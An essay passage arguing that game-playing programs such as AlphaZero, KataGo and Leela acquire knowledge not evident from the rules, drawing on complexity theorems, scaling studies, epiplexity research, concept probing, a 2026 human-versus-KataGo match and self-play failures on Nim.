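In chess and Go, the computation needed to work out who wins provably grows with the size of the board. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given position takes exponential time in chess generalised to an n-by-n board. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983, under the basic ko rule, which stops a player from immediately recreating the previous position. The proofs show how to build positions that imitate other computations, including ones that provably take exponentially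 long. Unlike many results about hard problems, they do not depend on an unproved assumption.

These theorems concern the hardest positions on ever larger boards. They do not establish how long it would take to solve ordinary chess, which is a single finite problem on 64 squares, and they do not rule out excellent play without a solution. But they refute the closeness claim as a general principle, because the computation needed to work out the consequences of n-by-n chess grows beyond any practical limit as n increases, even though the rules fit on a page for every n.

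### How 2.9 billion positions can be enough

Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, which gives 3^361, or about 1.7 × 10^172, arrangements. John Tromp calculated in 2016 that about 2 × 10^170 of them are legal. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps on 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions in total, which is one for every 7 × 10^160 legal ones. Its searches examined many more. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, with 4.9 million games, perhaps 200 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, examined around 1.6 trillion positions, or one for every 10^158 legal ones.

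Most legal Go positions look like randomly scattered stones and would never arise in a sensible game, so the ratio exaggerates the difficulty. Still, almost every serious game soon reaches a position nobody has seen before, where a program that had only memorised its training positions would have no basis for choosing a move.

A small sample of Go positions is useful because positions share structure. If a coin toss had decided the value of each position, a program could learn nothing about the others from 2.9 billion samples. As a simplified example, suppose the board is divided into 40 blocks of nine points, ignoring the one point left over, and a position's value is the sum of its blocks' scores. Each block has 3^9 = 19,683 possible patterns, so 40 separate tables would hold about 790,000 scores. If a pattern were worth the same everywhere on the board, one table of 19,683 scores would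 be enough. A program could fill in the common entries from a modest number of games and then evaluate boards that hadn't appeared in them. Real Go is more complicated because groups of stones affect each other across the whole board, so a network also has to learn how patterns combine.

Chess offers a more direct test of how far networks generalise. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the winning chances after every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict these estimates. It solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data. In a smaller experiment, the larger networks began to memorise their training set when it contained only 10,000 games,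 but not when it contained 100,000.

Self-play also benefits from sampling some positions more often than others. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted how often positions occurred when AlphaZero-style programs played Connect Four and the board game Pentago. The n-th most common position occurred with a frequency roughly proportional to 1/n, as words do in a language. Random play produced nearly the same pattern, so it comes mainly from the way games branch. In Connect Four, the networks' predictions were most accurate for the most common positions, even though a conventional solver needs the most time for those because so much of the game remains. Training therefore improves the network most on the positions it will meet most often.

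### The price of strength in training

Ratings usually compare programs only with each other, which leaves open how far all of them are from perfect play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, avoided this problem by using Hex, in which two players place tokens on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. An existing program plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 and fitted a curve to the best strength at each level of computation. Three regularities came out of this:

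- Ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points, until the program reached perfect play.
- Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven.
- On the 9-by-9 board, ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search during play.

Jones was surprised that training and search traded off so simply. The explanation Jones suggests is that search during play has to deal with only one position, whereas training has to improve the network across all the positions that may arise.

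In Hex, a program with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the time. The same odds result from a simple contest in which each player draws a quantity of random numbers proportional to its computation, and the player with the highest number wins. Perhaps a stronger Hex program has simply sampled more strategies and kept a better one. This match in odds is what one would expect if strength came from searching a fixed space more thoroughly, though Jones treated it as a possible coincidence.

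Training a program to play perfectly on the 9-by-9 board took just under three hours on one graphics card. If the factor of seven continued to hold, a 19-by-19 board would take the same card nearly 100,000 years. Nobody has tested the trend that far, but it shows how enlarging the board alone can make an easy game impractical to master.

Better methods reduce the computation needed to learn Go. KataGo, a Go program by David Wu, learns by self-play from a random start and uses no human games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compares it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, which used about 74 years of computing time on one type of graphics processor. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo with 1.4 years of computing time on the same type of processor (19 days on fewer than 30 of them), about a fiftieth as much. It also trained on 241 million positions, about a twelfth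 as many as AlphaZero.

To find out where the saving came from, Wu repeated a two-day run with one feature removed at a time and estimated how much longer training took to reach the same strength:

| Feature removed | What it does | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|
| Varied search length | Gives most moves a quick search, so that more games finish, and trains only on moves with a full search | 1.37 times |
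| Forced exploration | Makes the search try unlikely moves, then leaves the bad ones out of the training data | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | Lets the network use information from the whole board at once | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the reply | Trains the network to predict the opponent's next move as well | 1.30 times |
| Predicting score and ownership | Trains the network to predict the final margin and who ends up with each point | 1.65 times |
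| Go-specific aids | Supply hand-made inputs, such as which stones a ladder can capture, and shorten the end of the game | 1.55 times |

The factors multiply to about nine. Wu thought this estimate was too low because several features were still becoming more useful when the short runs stopped. Wu also attributed some of the remaining gap to differences in engineering.

The last two rows bear on the dispute over built-in knowledge. Final scores and ownership come straight from the rules of Go, but they give the network more specific feedback. After a loss, it can learn which part of the board it misjudged, rather than only that it lost. KataGo's Go-specific inputs rely on concepts that human players worked out, such as ladders, which AlphaGo Zero was slow to discover. By Wu's figures, this kind of help saved about a third of the training time, though self-play could also find these concepts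 with more computation.

KataGo has improved a great deal since then. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's later networks took more than 15,000 processor-days to train, compared with 513 for the original. It describes the later networks as even stronger, although opponents trained specifically against them could beat them.

### Paying during the game or in advance

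A trained network can play without searching by choosing the move it gives the highest probability. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, the network from the 40-day run had a rating of 3,055 when it played this way and 5,185 when it searched. The weights were identical, so the difference of more than 2,000 points came entirely from computation during the game.

Ruoss and colleagues ran a similar comparison in chess, with ratings from a tournament among programs:

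| Program | Network's preferred move | Comparing positions one move ahead | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Leela's better network, searching only one move ahead, played almost as well as AlphaZero's older network with 400 simulations. Knowledge stored in weights can also make up for slower search. Silver and colleagues reported that in the first match against Stockfish, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. AlphaZero also gained more than Stockfish from extra thinking time.

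The 270-million-weight network that learned from Stockfish's estimates reached a rating of 2,299 in the same tournament without search. On Lichess, its rating in fast games was 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but also only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggested several reasons for the gap, including that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs may punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. When the network's five best moves all looked completely winning, it used Stockfish so that it would not keep switching between different ways to win.

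This network learned from the results of Stockfish's searches, not from the rules alone. Producing that training data took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish's time on one processor. The data also contained some human chess knowledge, because Stockfish's own evaluation network had learned from an earlier version that used human rules of thumb. Training compressed much of this work into a function that needs no search tree, but the network remained weaker than Stockfish.

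Better network design has since greatly reduced the computation needed to play without search. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained a network of similar size on self-play games from the Leela project. It reached a rating of 2,347 while using about a thirtieth of the computation per move. They focused mainly on how the network represents the relation between two squares. Distance alone is a poor guide to that relation, because a bishop in one corner can affect the opposite corner. Another network from the project, BT4, plays at grandmaster level from its move probabilities alone, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

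Monroe and Chalmers also describe a game in which Leela, in a lost position, built a *fortress*, a set-up that the stronger side cannot break. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated the game as overwhelmingly won for itself, and it kept that evaluation for over 100 moves. Their network, without searching, gave 92.8 percent probability to the only move that drew and rated a draw as by far the most likely result. But a short search also finds many tactics that a network alone misses.

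The strongest programs still combine both kinds of computation. In April 2026, Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444 on a standard list of chess engines quoted in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). These ratings use a different scale from the tournament above.

### Rising strength under fixed rules

In all these experiments the rules stayed the same while strength rose with computation and better methods, as we would expect if strength is limited by the computation needed for search. If the useful consequences of the rules were easy to find, programs would find them early and further computation would add little. This happens in tic-tac-toe and on the smallest Hex boards. Jones's curves for Hex flatten at perfect play, where the deductive closure of the rules does limit strength. In larger games, programs improve over an enormous range before they get near that point.

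Larger networks do not always play better. Neumann and Gros found that in checkers and in Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, playing strength fell once networks grew beyond a certain size. Some late positions come up unusually often in these games, and the largest networks got better at those while getting worse at more important early ones. Oware programs trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the limit came from the training method, and stronger play was still possible.

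If each gain of 500 points takes ten times as much computation as the last, a program on a fixed computer will soon more or less stop improving. A defender of the axiom-ceiling argument can fairly point to this limit, which may matter more in practice than any other. But the argument is about a different limit, the deductive closure of the game's rules. A faster computer or a better method, such as the one behind KataGo's fiftyfold saving, lets a program improve further without changing that closure.

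In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence if developers can supply unlimited practice or built-in knowledge, because they can then produce as much skill as they like without giving the system any general ability. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge and experience. The game programs do poorly by this standard. Someone who played ten games of Go a day would need over a thousand years to play the 4.2 million games KataGo trained on, and an AlphaZero network trained on chess cannot play shogi.

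Chollet is right that these results do not demonstrate general ability. But his objection assumes that practice can produce skill, which counts against the axiom-ceiling argument. Nobody supplied that skill along with the rules, and in Go it exceeded what people had learned in centuries of play. His standard does matter for judging who became better at learning. KataGo needed far less practice than AlphaZero, partly because of built-in aids that Chollet would count against it, but Wu, not the program, devised those improvements. During its 19 days of training, KataGo became much better at Go, while its method of learning stayed as Wu had written it.

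## Where the knowledge in AlphaZero's network came from

The skill AlphaZero gains in training is stored in its network's tens of millions of weights. The rules of chess, by contrast, fit in a few hundred bytes, and the training program is also fairly short. Two standard theorems show that processing a small input cannot produce a large amount of information. They are the basis for an information-theory version of the axiom-ceiling argument, which is that the trained network contains almost nothing that was not already in the rules and the program.

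### Why processing seems unable to add information

*Shannon entropy* measures how uncertain the outcome of a random process is. It is the average number of bits needed to report the outcome to someone who already knows the probabilities: 1 bit for a fair coin toss, 3 bits for eight equally likely outcomes, and 0 for an outcome that is certain. Suppose a deterministic program f, which always gives the same output for the same input, processes a random input X. Anyone who knows X can work out f(X), so the output cannot be more uncertain than the input:

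H(f(X)) ≤ H(X)

*Kolmogorov complexity* applies to a single object instead of a random process. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops, which is the quantity Chaitin called an object's weight. It obeys a similar rule, where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

Suppose, using invented but plausible sizes, that the rules given to AlphaZero take 500 bytes, its training program 100 kilobytes, and the seed for its random-number generator 8 bytes. The finished network has 20 million four-byte weights, or 80 megabytes. Anyone could recreate it by running the training again, so its Kolmogorov complexity is at most slightly over 100 kilobytes, about 1/800 of its stored size.

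The rest did not come from random numbers. Truly random starting weights and exploration noise would add many bits to the final network, but those bits are unrelated to chess, so they contain no hints about good moves. The untrained network also had random weights, and it played at random. Training runs with different random numbers reached similar strength.

Both theorems are correct, but neither quantity measures knowledge of chess. The rules fix the value of every position, so the value has zero entropy even if nobody knows it, and by Shannon's measure someone who learns it gains no information. Perfect play also has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can play perfectly by backward induction, although it would take far too long to run. By this measure, perfect play contains less information than an untrained network with truly random weights.

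### Information for an observer with limited time

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the assumption that the observer can compute without limit. Such an observer could use a description of AlphaZero's training in place of the trained network, but anyone else would need thousands of hours of computing to get the network from the description. The paper therefore defines information relative to an observer with only a fixed amount of computing time, T.

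The observer has to describe some data X as briefly as possible, using a program P that assigns a probability to every possible version of the data. The description has two parts, the program itself and the details that the program fails to predict. Among all programs that run within the time limit, let P* be the one that makes the total shortest:

P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

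Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and E[log 1/P(X)] is the average number of bits still needed to encode X once the observer has the program. The length of P* is the data's *epiplexity* (short for "epistemic complexity"), which measures the structure that the observer can extract. The remaining bits are the data's *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random to the observer.

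An invented example shows how the time limit matters. Suppose a short rule has produced a million bits of data, and the observer can choose between three programs:

| Program | Length in bits | Bits left over | Total | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin toss | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | very little |
| Uses recurring patterns | 20,000 | 600,000 | 620,000 | moderate |
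| Reruns the original rule | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | enormous |

An observer with a moderate amount of time has to use the patterns, so the epiplexity is 20,000 bits. An observer with an enormous amount of time can rerun the rule instead, so the epiplexity falls to 1,000 bits, the length of the program that does this. Finzi and colleagues describe chess in much the same way. With unlimited computation, the best strategy is a short program that searches the whole game tree. With a realistic amount, a strong player needs something like AlphaZero's network, which is much longer than that program. The training computation produces the extra information.

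Their main experiment uses *elementary cellular automata*. These are rows of cells that are each on or off, and at every step each cell's new state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations of three cells, so eight bits specify a complete rule. Finzi and colleagues gave language models the state of a 64-cell row and trained them to predict its state 48 steps later. They compared three rules:

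| Rule | How a cell changes | What the models learned | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state | Almost perfect prediction, very quickly | low | low |
| 30 | Takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state if the cell itself or its right neighbour is on; otherwise copies the left neighbour | Nothing useful | low | high |
| 54 | Flips if at least one neighbour is on | Steadily better prediction with more computation | high | medium |

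Rule 15 moves the pattern along the row and flips every cell at each step, and over 48 steps the flips cancel out. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the models found no shortcut. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel and collide, which a model can learn to recognise. All three rules are equally short and ran for the same number of steps, so neither the length of a rule nor the amount of computation determines how much there is to learn.

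A second experiment with rule 54 is closer to the contrast between AlphaZero and exhaustive search. Some models had to predict the state after 64 steps directly, while others first wrote out every fourth intermediate state. With less computation, the direct models did better, and they extracted more structure as their computation increased. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. The step-by-step models had probably learned the short rule itself and were applying it repeatedly. Chess programs are far from the corresponding point, since none could search the full game tree.

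A good random-number generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short seed into a long output that no reasonably fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues proved that such an output has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. So a deterministic process can create information for an observer with limited computing power, but a random-number generator creates only unpredictable information, which a network can't learn from.

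Another experiment used human chess games from Lichess. One group of models read each game's moves followed by the final position, and the other read the position first. Both orders contain the same information by classical measures. Working out the position from the moves is easy, but predicting the moves from the position requires the model to infer how the game could have got there. The models had between 1 million and 160 million weights and trained on about 5 billion characters. At larger computing budgets, the position-first order was harder to predict but had higher epiplexity.

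They then trained a 10-million-weight model from each group on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The position-first model's extra structure made it clearly better at sorting positions into nine classes by which side was ahead and by how much, but made little difference on difficult chess puzzles. Epiplexity counts structure of every kind, so a high value does not guarantee strong play.

### Logical depth, and what remains unproved

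The physicist Charles Bennett had proposed a different measure in 1988, *logical depth*, which is the number of steps that a nearly shortest program takes to produce an object. A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A million coin tosses are shallow too, because the shortest program contains them and copies them out. A complete table of chess values would probably be very deep, because a short program can generate it but appears to need an astronomical number of steps.

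Epiplexity measures length under a fixed time limit. Logical depth measures time with the length roughly fixed, so it is closer to the amount of computation a search needs. Bennett also proved a "slow growth law", according to which a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. This law is close to the principle in the information-theory argument, but it limits how quickly a program can get something valuable out of simple rules and does not stop a program that runs for long enough.

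Finzi and colleagues object that logical depth leaves out the observer. The output of a random-number generator is shallow, because a short program produces it quickly, yet it looks completely random to anyone without the seed. Depth is also hard to establish for a real object. AlphaZero's training time was enough for its method, but a faster method may exist, as KataGo's more efficient training in Go suggests.

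The theory of epiplexity also has gaps. Finzi and colleagues proved that data with high epiplexity exist, but their proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist, though nobody has proved it. The proof also guarantees only a tiny amount of structure, which grows with the logarithm of the data's length. Finzi and colleagues think the structure in a program's output can probably exceed the program's length by an arbitrarily large amount, but they have not proved this.

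The paper does not measure the epiplexity of AlphaZero's network, so its account of the network is an argument by analogy with its smaller experiments. Its measurements are also rough. The simpler of its two methods adds up how far a model's prediction error lies above its final level over the course of training. This typically gives a value several times larger than the more rigorous method does, although the two usually rank datasets in a similar order.

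The amount of information in AlphaZero's network also depends on what the observer already knows and how long it can compute, so no single figure is correct for everyone. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies epiplexity to markets, points out that the epiplexity of a simulator's output can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. Chess players have the code, since they know the rules. But the code removes the need to learn patterns only if the observer can run it for long enough, and nobody has enough time to do that for chess.

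### Was the knowledge new to people?

None of these measures can show whether a network has rediscovered what chess players already knew or found something else. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for familiar chess concepts in the network. They tested whether simple functions, called *probes*, could predict a concept such as material balance or king safety from the network's internal activity. If a probe succeeds on new positions, that activity contains the information in an accessible form. Repeating the test across layers and stages of training shows where and when a concept appears.

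Many human concepts appeared in the network during training, although it had never seen a human game. Kramnik also compared games from successive stages of training. Between 16,000 and 32,000 steps, he saw the program get much better at valuing pieces. By 64,000 steps it understood king safety better, and by 128,000 it was better at judging which attacks would succeed. Probes cannot prove that the network uses a concept when it chooses a move, but the results suggest that much of what people learned about chess over centuries can be recovered from the rules.

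In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind looked for concepts in AlphaZero's network that people lacked. They compared the network's internal activity on positions from AlphaZero's games and from human games, and found features in AlphaZero's games that were missing from the human ones. To filter out meaningless features, they kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI system through example positions.

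They then tested the concepts on four of the world's top grandmasters. Each tried to solve a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's choices in positions that illustrated the same concepts, and then tried to solve new positions. All four did better after the study phase. Four people are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and practice with this kind of puzzle may have helped. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* notes that AlphaZero evaluates positions on the assumption of perfect play, whereas people have other aims in a game. Some of its unfamiliar moves may therefore be less useful to a person facing a fallible opponent. But the grandmasters had known the rules since childhood, so anything they learned from AlphaZero's moves was a consequence of the rules that they had missed.

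Larger-scale evidence comes from Go. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to compare the winning chances after each human move with those after the program's own choice, a comparison that involved 58 billion simulated game patterns. The quality of human moves improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Professionals also played previously unseen moves more often, and these became more strongly associated with good decisions.

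The study compares play in different periods, so it cannot prove that the programs caused the improvement. Players who memorise the openings a program plays most often will also score well when a similar program grades their moves. Still, the timing fits the simplest explanation, that professionals learned from the programs.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat KataGo 2 to 1 in a three-game series in Seoul. Shin had a two-stone handicap, so he took Black and began every game with two stones already on the board. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, leaves out this important condition.

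| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points |

The first game lasted 245 moves, according to 이's *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (2026). The time limits favoured Shin. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. The hardware was modest. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分* lists four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020, but it is an automatically generated summary and so a weak source.

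羊城晚报 values the two stones at about 17 points. By that estimate, KataGo made up 12 or 13 points in the second game and 5 or 6 in the third, so it probably outplayed Shin even in the games it lost. The calculation is rough because a player who is ahead will often give up a few points to keep the position simple, as Shin did. In the second game he chose a long opening sequence that settled much of the board early, and he said afterwards that midway through he had thought he was losing. In the third he avoided fights and secured territory.

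His result was better than most people in the Go world expected. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) cites a Korean newspaper as observing that KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals. The match suggests that, under these conditions, the gap between the best human player and KataGo is about two stones. Three games are too few for a more precise estimate, because a player with a 30 percent chance of winning each game would still win a best-of-three match about one time in five.

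The result shows little about even games, in which AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol and a later version beat Ke Jie 3 to 0 in 2017. It also doesn't show what people can discover by themselves, since today's professionals study with Go programs. With more time or faster hardware, KataGo would search more positions per move, and the handicap Shin needs would probably grow. Nobody has solved Go on the full board, so the number of stones either of them would need against a perfect player is unknown.

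## What self-play misses in Nim and Go

Some games smaller than Go have a known exact answer for every position, so researchers can train an AlphaZero-style program from the rules and then check each of its moves. Nim is one of these games. A person can play it perfectly with pencil and paper, but a program that learned it by self-play did badly once the board was slightly larger.

### Nim and its exact solution

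In Nim, two players face several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player chooses one heap and removes one or more counters from it. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

Charles Bouton published the complete solution in 1901. Write the size of each heap in binary, line the numbers up, and count the ones in each column. A column with an odd count gets a 1 and a column with an even count gets a 0. The resulting row of digits is the *nim-sum*. If it is zero, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise that player can win. Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

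| Heap | Size | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| d | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| e | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Count of ones | | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Nim-sum | | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The player to move has to make every column even, which means flipping one digit in each of the eights, twos and ones columns. Only heap e has a 1 in the eights column, so the player must take from that heap. Flipping those three digits turns 1001 (nine) into 0010 (two), so the player takes seven counters, and every other move loses.

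The method works because a move changes only one heap. If every column is even, any move makes at least one column odd. If some column is odd, a player can make every column even by picking a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flipping that heap's digits in all the odd columns. This move is legal because the leftmost changed digit goes from 1 to 0, which makes the heap smaller. A player who leaves every column even can do so again on every later turn. The opponent can then never empty the board, because an empty board has every column even, so the player eventually takes the last counter.

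### What self-play learned about Nim

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on boards with five, six and seven heaps. The heaps start with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and the larger boards add heaps of 11 and 13. (A game is *impartial* if both players have the same moves available, unlike chess, where each player moves only their own pieces.)

| Heaps | Positions | Simulations per move | Correct predictions of the winner | Network's choice of move |
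|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90 percent | much better than random |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60 percent | smaller advantage over random |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50 percent | almost the same as random |

The 90 percent score for five heaps is less impressive than it looks, and the network's choice of move is a better test. Only 384 of the 3,840 positions have a nim-sum of zero, so a network that rated every position as won for the player to move would also score 90 percent. On seven heaps, the same constant answer would score about 94 percent, far more than the trained network did. The network probably didn't settle on that answer because the players alternate, so the eventual loser was to move in about half the positions in its training games.

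The position in the table above was one of the program's failures. The trained network gave 97.4 percent probability to taking eight counters from heap e, which loses because the opponent can reply by removing all of heap b. The network's value output correctly rated the resulting position as almost certainly lost. But by the percentages Zhou and Riis report, the search visited the winning move only once in 65,536 simulations and about nine times in 4.2 million. Five-heap Nim has only 3,840 positions, so the longer search ran more than a thousand simulations per position. As is normal for testing, Zhou and Riis had switched off the random noise that makes the search try unlikely moves in training.

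Search did find the only winning move in a six-heap position where the network also favoured losing moves, though less strongly. That move had 54 percent of the visits after 65,536 simulations and 99 percent after 4.2 million. But at the start of the seven-heap game, the network rated all moves about equally and every resulting position as roughly even. This gave the search little guidance, and four million simulations did not identify a winning move.

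### Why parity gives no partial signal

Each column of the nim-sum records the *parity* of a count, meaning whether it is odd or even. The simplest form of Nim shows why parity is hard to learn. Suppose there are 20 heaps, each either empty or holding one counter. Each move removes one counter, so the player to move wins if the number left is odd. If one heap is hidden and equally likely to be full or empty, the chance that the total is odd is exactly one half whatever the other 19 hold, so seeing 19 heaps is no more useful than seeing none. In chess, by contrast, someone who sees most of the board and notices that one side has an extra queen will usually be right about who is winning.

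A neural network learns through many small adjustments, each of which slightly reduces its errors. A chess network can learn that queens are valuable, then that exposed kings are in danger, and predict better after each step. But in this form of Nim, a rule that takes account of 19 heaps out of 20 predicts no better than chance, so learning most of the right rule doesn't reduce the network's errors. The network can memorise positions, which works on small boards, but this helps little with similar positions. Adding one counter reverses the answer, so the values of positions look almost random to a learner without the exact rule.

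Self-play makes this worse by producing wrong labels. In early games both sides blunder constantly, so the player in a winning position often loses, and the network learns from that result. In chess the side with the advantage still wins more often than not, but a tendency that weak helps much less in learning parity. Zhou and Riis cite their own earlier experiments, in which a modest share of wrong labels left a network guessing the parity of moderately long strings.

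They also ran two control experiments on five heaps to check that parity was the problem. In one, they replaced the network with lookup tables that stored a separate entry for each position, and kept the rest of the training the same. The tables' preferred moves were right about 80 percent of the time, roughly twice as often as the network's. So self-play and search were producing useful information at this size, but the network was failing to learn from it.

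The other experiment used a version of Nim in which each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those. The best strategy in this version is to take one counter at a time, because the player who runs out first loses. With the same network and settings, the program learned this within ten rounds of training.

A conventional program can solve all these boards almost at once. Seven-heap Nim has 645,120 positions with an average of 24.5 moves each, so backward induction has to check about 16 million moves, which takes an ordinary computer a few seconds at most. The nim-sum needs only a handful of operations per position. As with ladders in Go, the difficulty depends on the method. Self-play started from the same rules as backward induction but could not find the right move in seven-heap Nim.

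The study was small. The network had one main layer with 128 units, and the search used at most 100 simulations per move in training, compared with AlphaZero's 800. The network also processed the heaps in order, although their order makes no difference in Nim. Zhou and Riis tried adding layers, which often made training unstable, but they did not test a wide range of designs and do not claim that AlphaZero-style programs can never learn the game. The failure at seven heaps therefore does not establish a fixed limit. There is still reason to expect trouble on larger boards, because the lack of a partial signal does not depend on the network's size.

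Parity also matters in some chess endings, where having to move is a disadvantage and the result depends on who runs out of harmless moves first. Zhou and Riis gave Leela Chess Zero a position in which the pawns behave like Nim heaps of three and two. Its network gave 50 percent probability to a losing pawn move and 21 percent to the winning one, but the search corrected this after examining three positions. Search usually makes up for such errors in ordinary chess, but in one position from a game against Stockfish, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after searching more than a million positions.

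### Do Riis's remedies bring in outside knowledge?

Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, looked for changes that would make perfect Nim easier for a network. He first considered simplified networks with a fixed number of layers and with weights and thresholds taken from a fixed, coarse scale. He proved that no such network of reasonable size can compute parity on boards of unlimited size. Real networks use finer arithmetic, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

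One remedy is to show the network the previous board as well as the current one. Suppose a player has just taken seven counters from heap e in the earlier example, which leaves heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 2 and a nim-sum of zero. The opponent then takes four counters from heap c and leaves 1. To find the new nim-sum, the player only has to compare the old and new sizes of heap c, instead of adding up all the columns again. Five is 101 in binary and one is 001, so they differ only in the fours column. The player can flip the same digit in heap d by taking four counters from it, which brings the nim-sum back to zero.

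In an experiment with 20 heaps and a million training examples, a network given both the previous and current boards learned to restore the nim-sum to zero, while one given only the current board did poorly. The training examples included the right answers, so the experiment did not test whether self-play would discover the method. The method works only if the previous nim-sum was zero, so a player who starts from an arbitrary position has to find the first winning move in some other way.

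Another remedy is a recurrent network, which reads one heap at a time and updates a stored summary. If the summary is the nim-sum so far, each update is easy. Riis proved that such a network exists but did not train one, and training may not find it. The earlier Nim program already used a recurrent network of a type that can represent parity in principle, but training did not find the right weights. A third proposal is to play the game out under several different fixed policies, whose results reveal separate digits of the nim-sum.

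These remedies add no information about Nim beyond its rules, because both players have already seen the previous board and a running total is a general-purpose tool. But Riis chose them because he already knew about the nim-sum, so they build some human insight into the design, much like KataGo's hand-made inputs for ladders. That insight follows from the rules, and Bouton worked it out long before computers could play the game, but it is still human help if the question is what a program can discover alone.

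### Checking every move in Connect Four and Chomp

Nim might be a special case, since its whole strategy is a parity calculation. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) ran a similar test on Connect Four and Chomp in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a line wins. In Chomp, players take turns picking a square from a rectangular grid and removing it together with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses. Chomp is impartial like Nim, but nobody knows a simple formula for playing it on every board.

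They trained three versions of the program. The first used ordinary self-play. The second, for Chomp only, also saw recent boards, as Riis had suggested for Nim. The third received an extra training signal from an exact solver, which marked the best moves in positions from the program's own games. The solver took no part in the search. Kong and colleagues then compared moves with the exact answers in 60 full games per version and in a few dozen positions reached by random play:

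| Game | Version | Correct moves in full games | Games without a mistake | Correct moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play | 78.5 percent | 0 of 60 | 59 percent |
| Connect Four | With solver's answers | 84.9 percent | 0 of 60 | 77 percent |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | Self-play | 60.9 percent | 0 of 60 | 50 percent |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | With recent boards | 48.3 percent | 0 of 60 | 18 percent |
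| Chomp, 9 by 10 | With solver's answers | 94.8 percent | 34 of 60 | 100 percent |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | Self-play | 47.4 percent | 0 of 60 | 40 percent |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | With recent boards | 46.3 percent | 0 of 60 | 29 percent |
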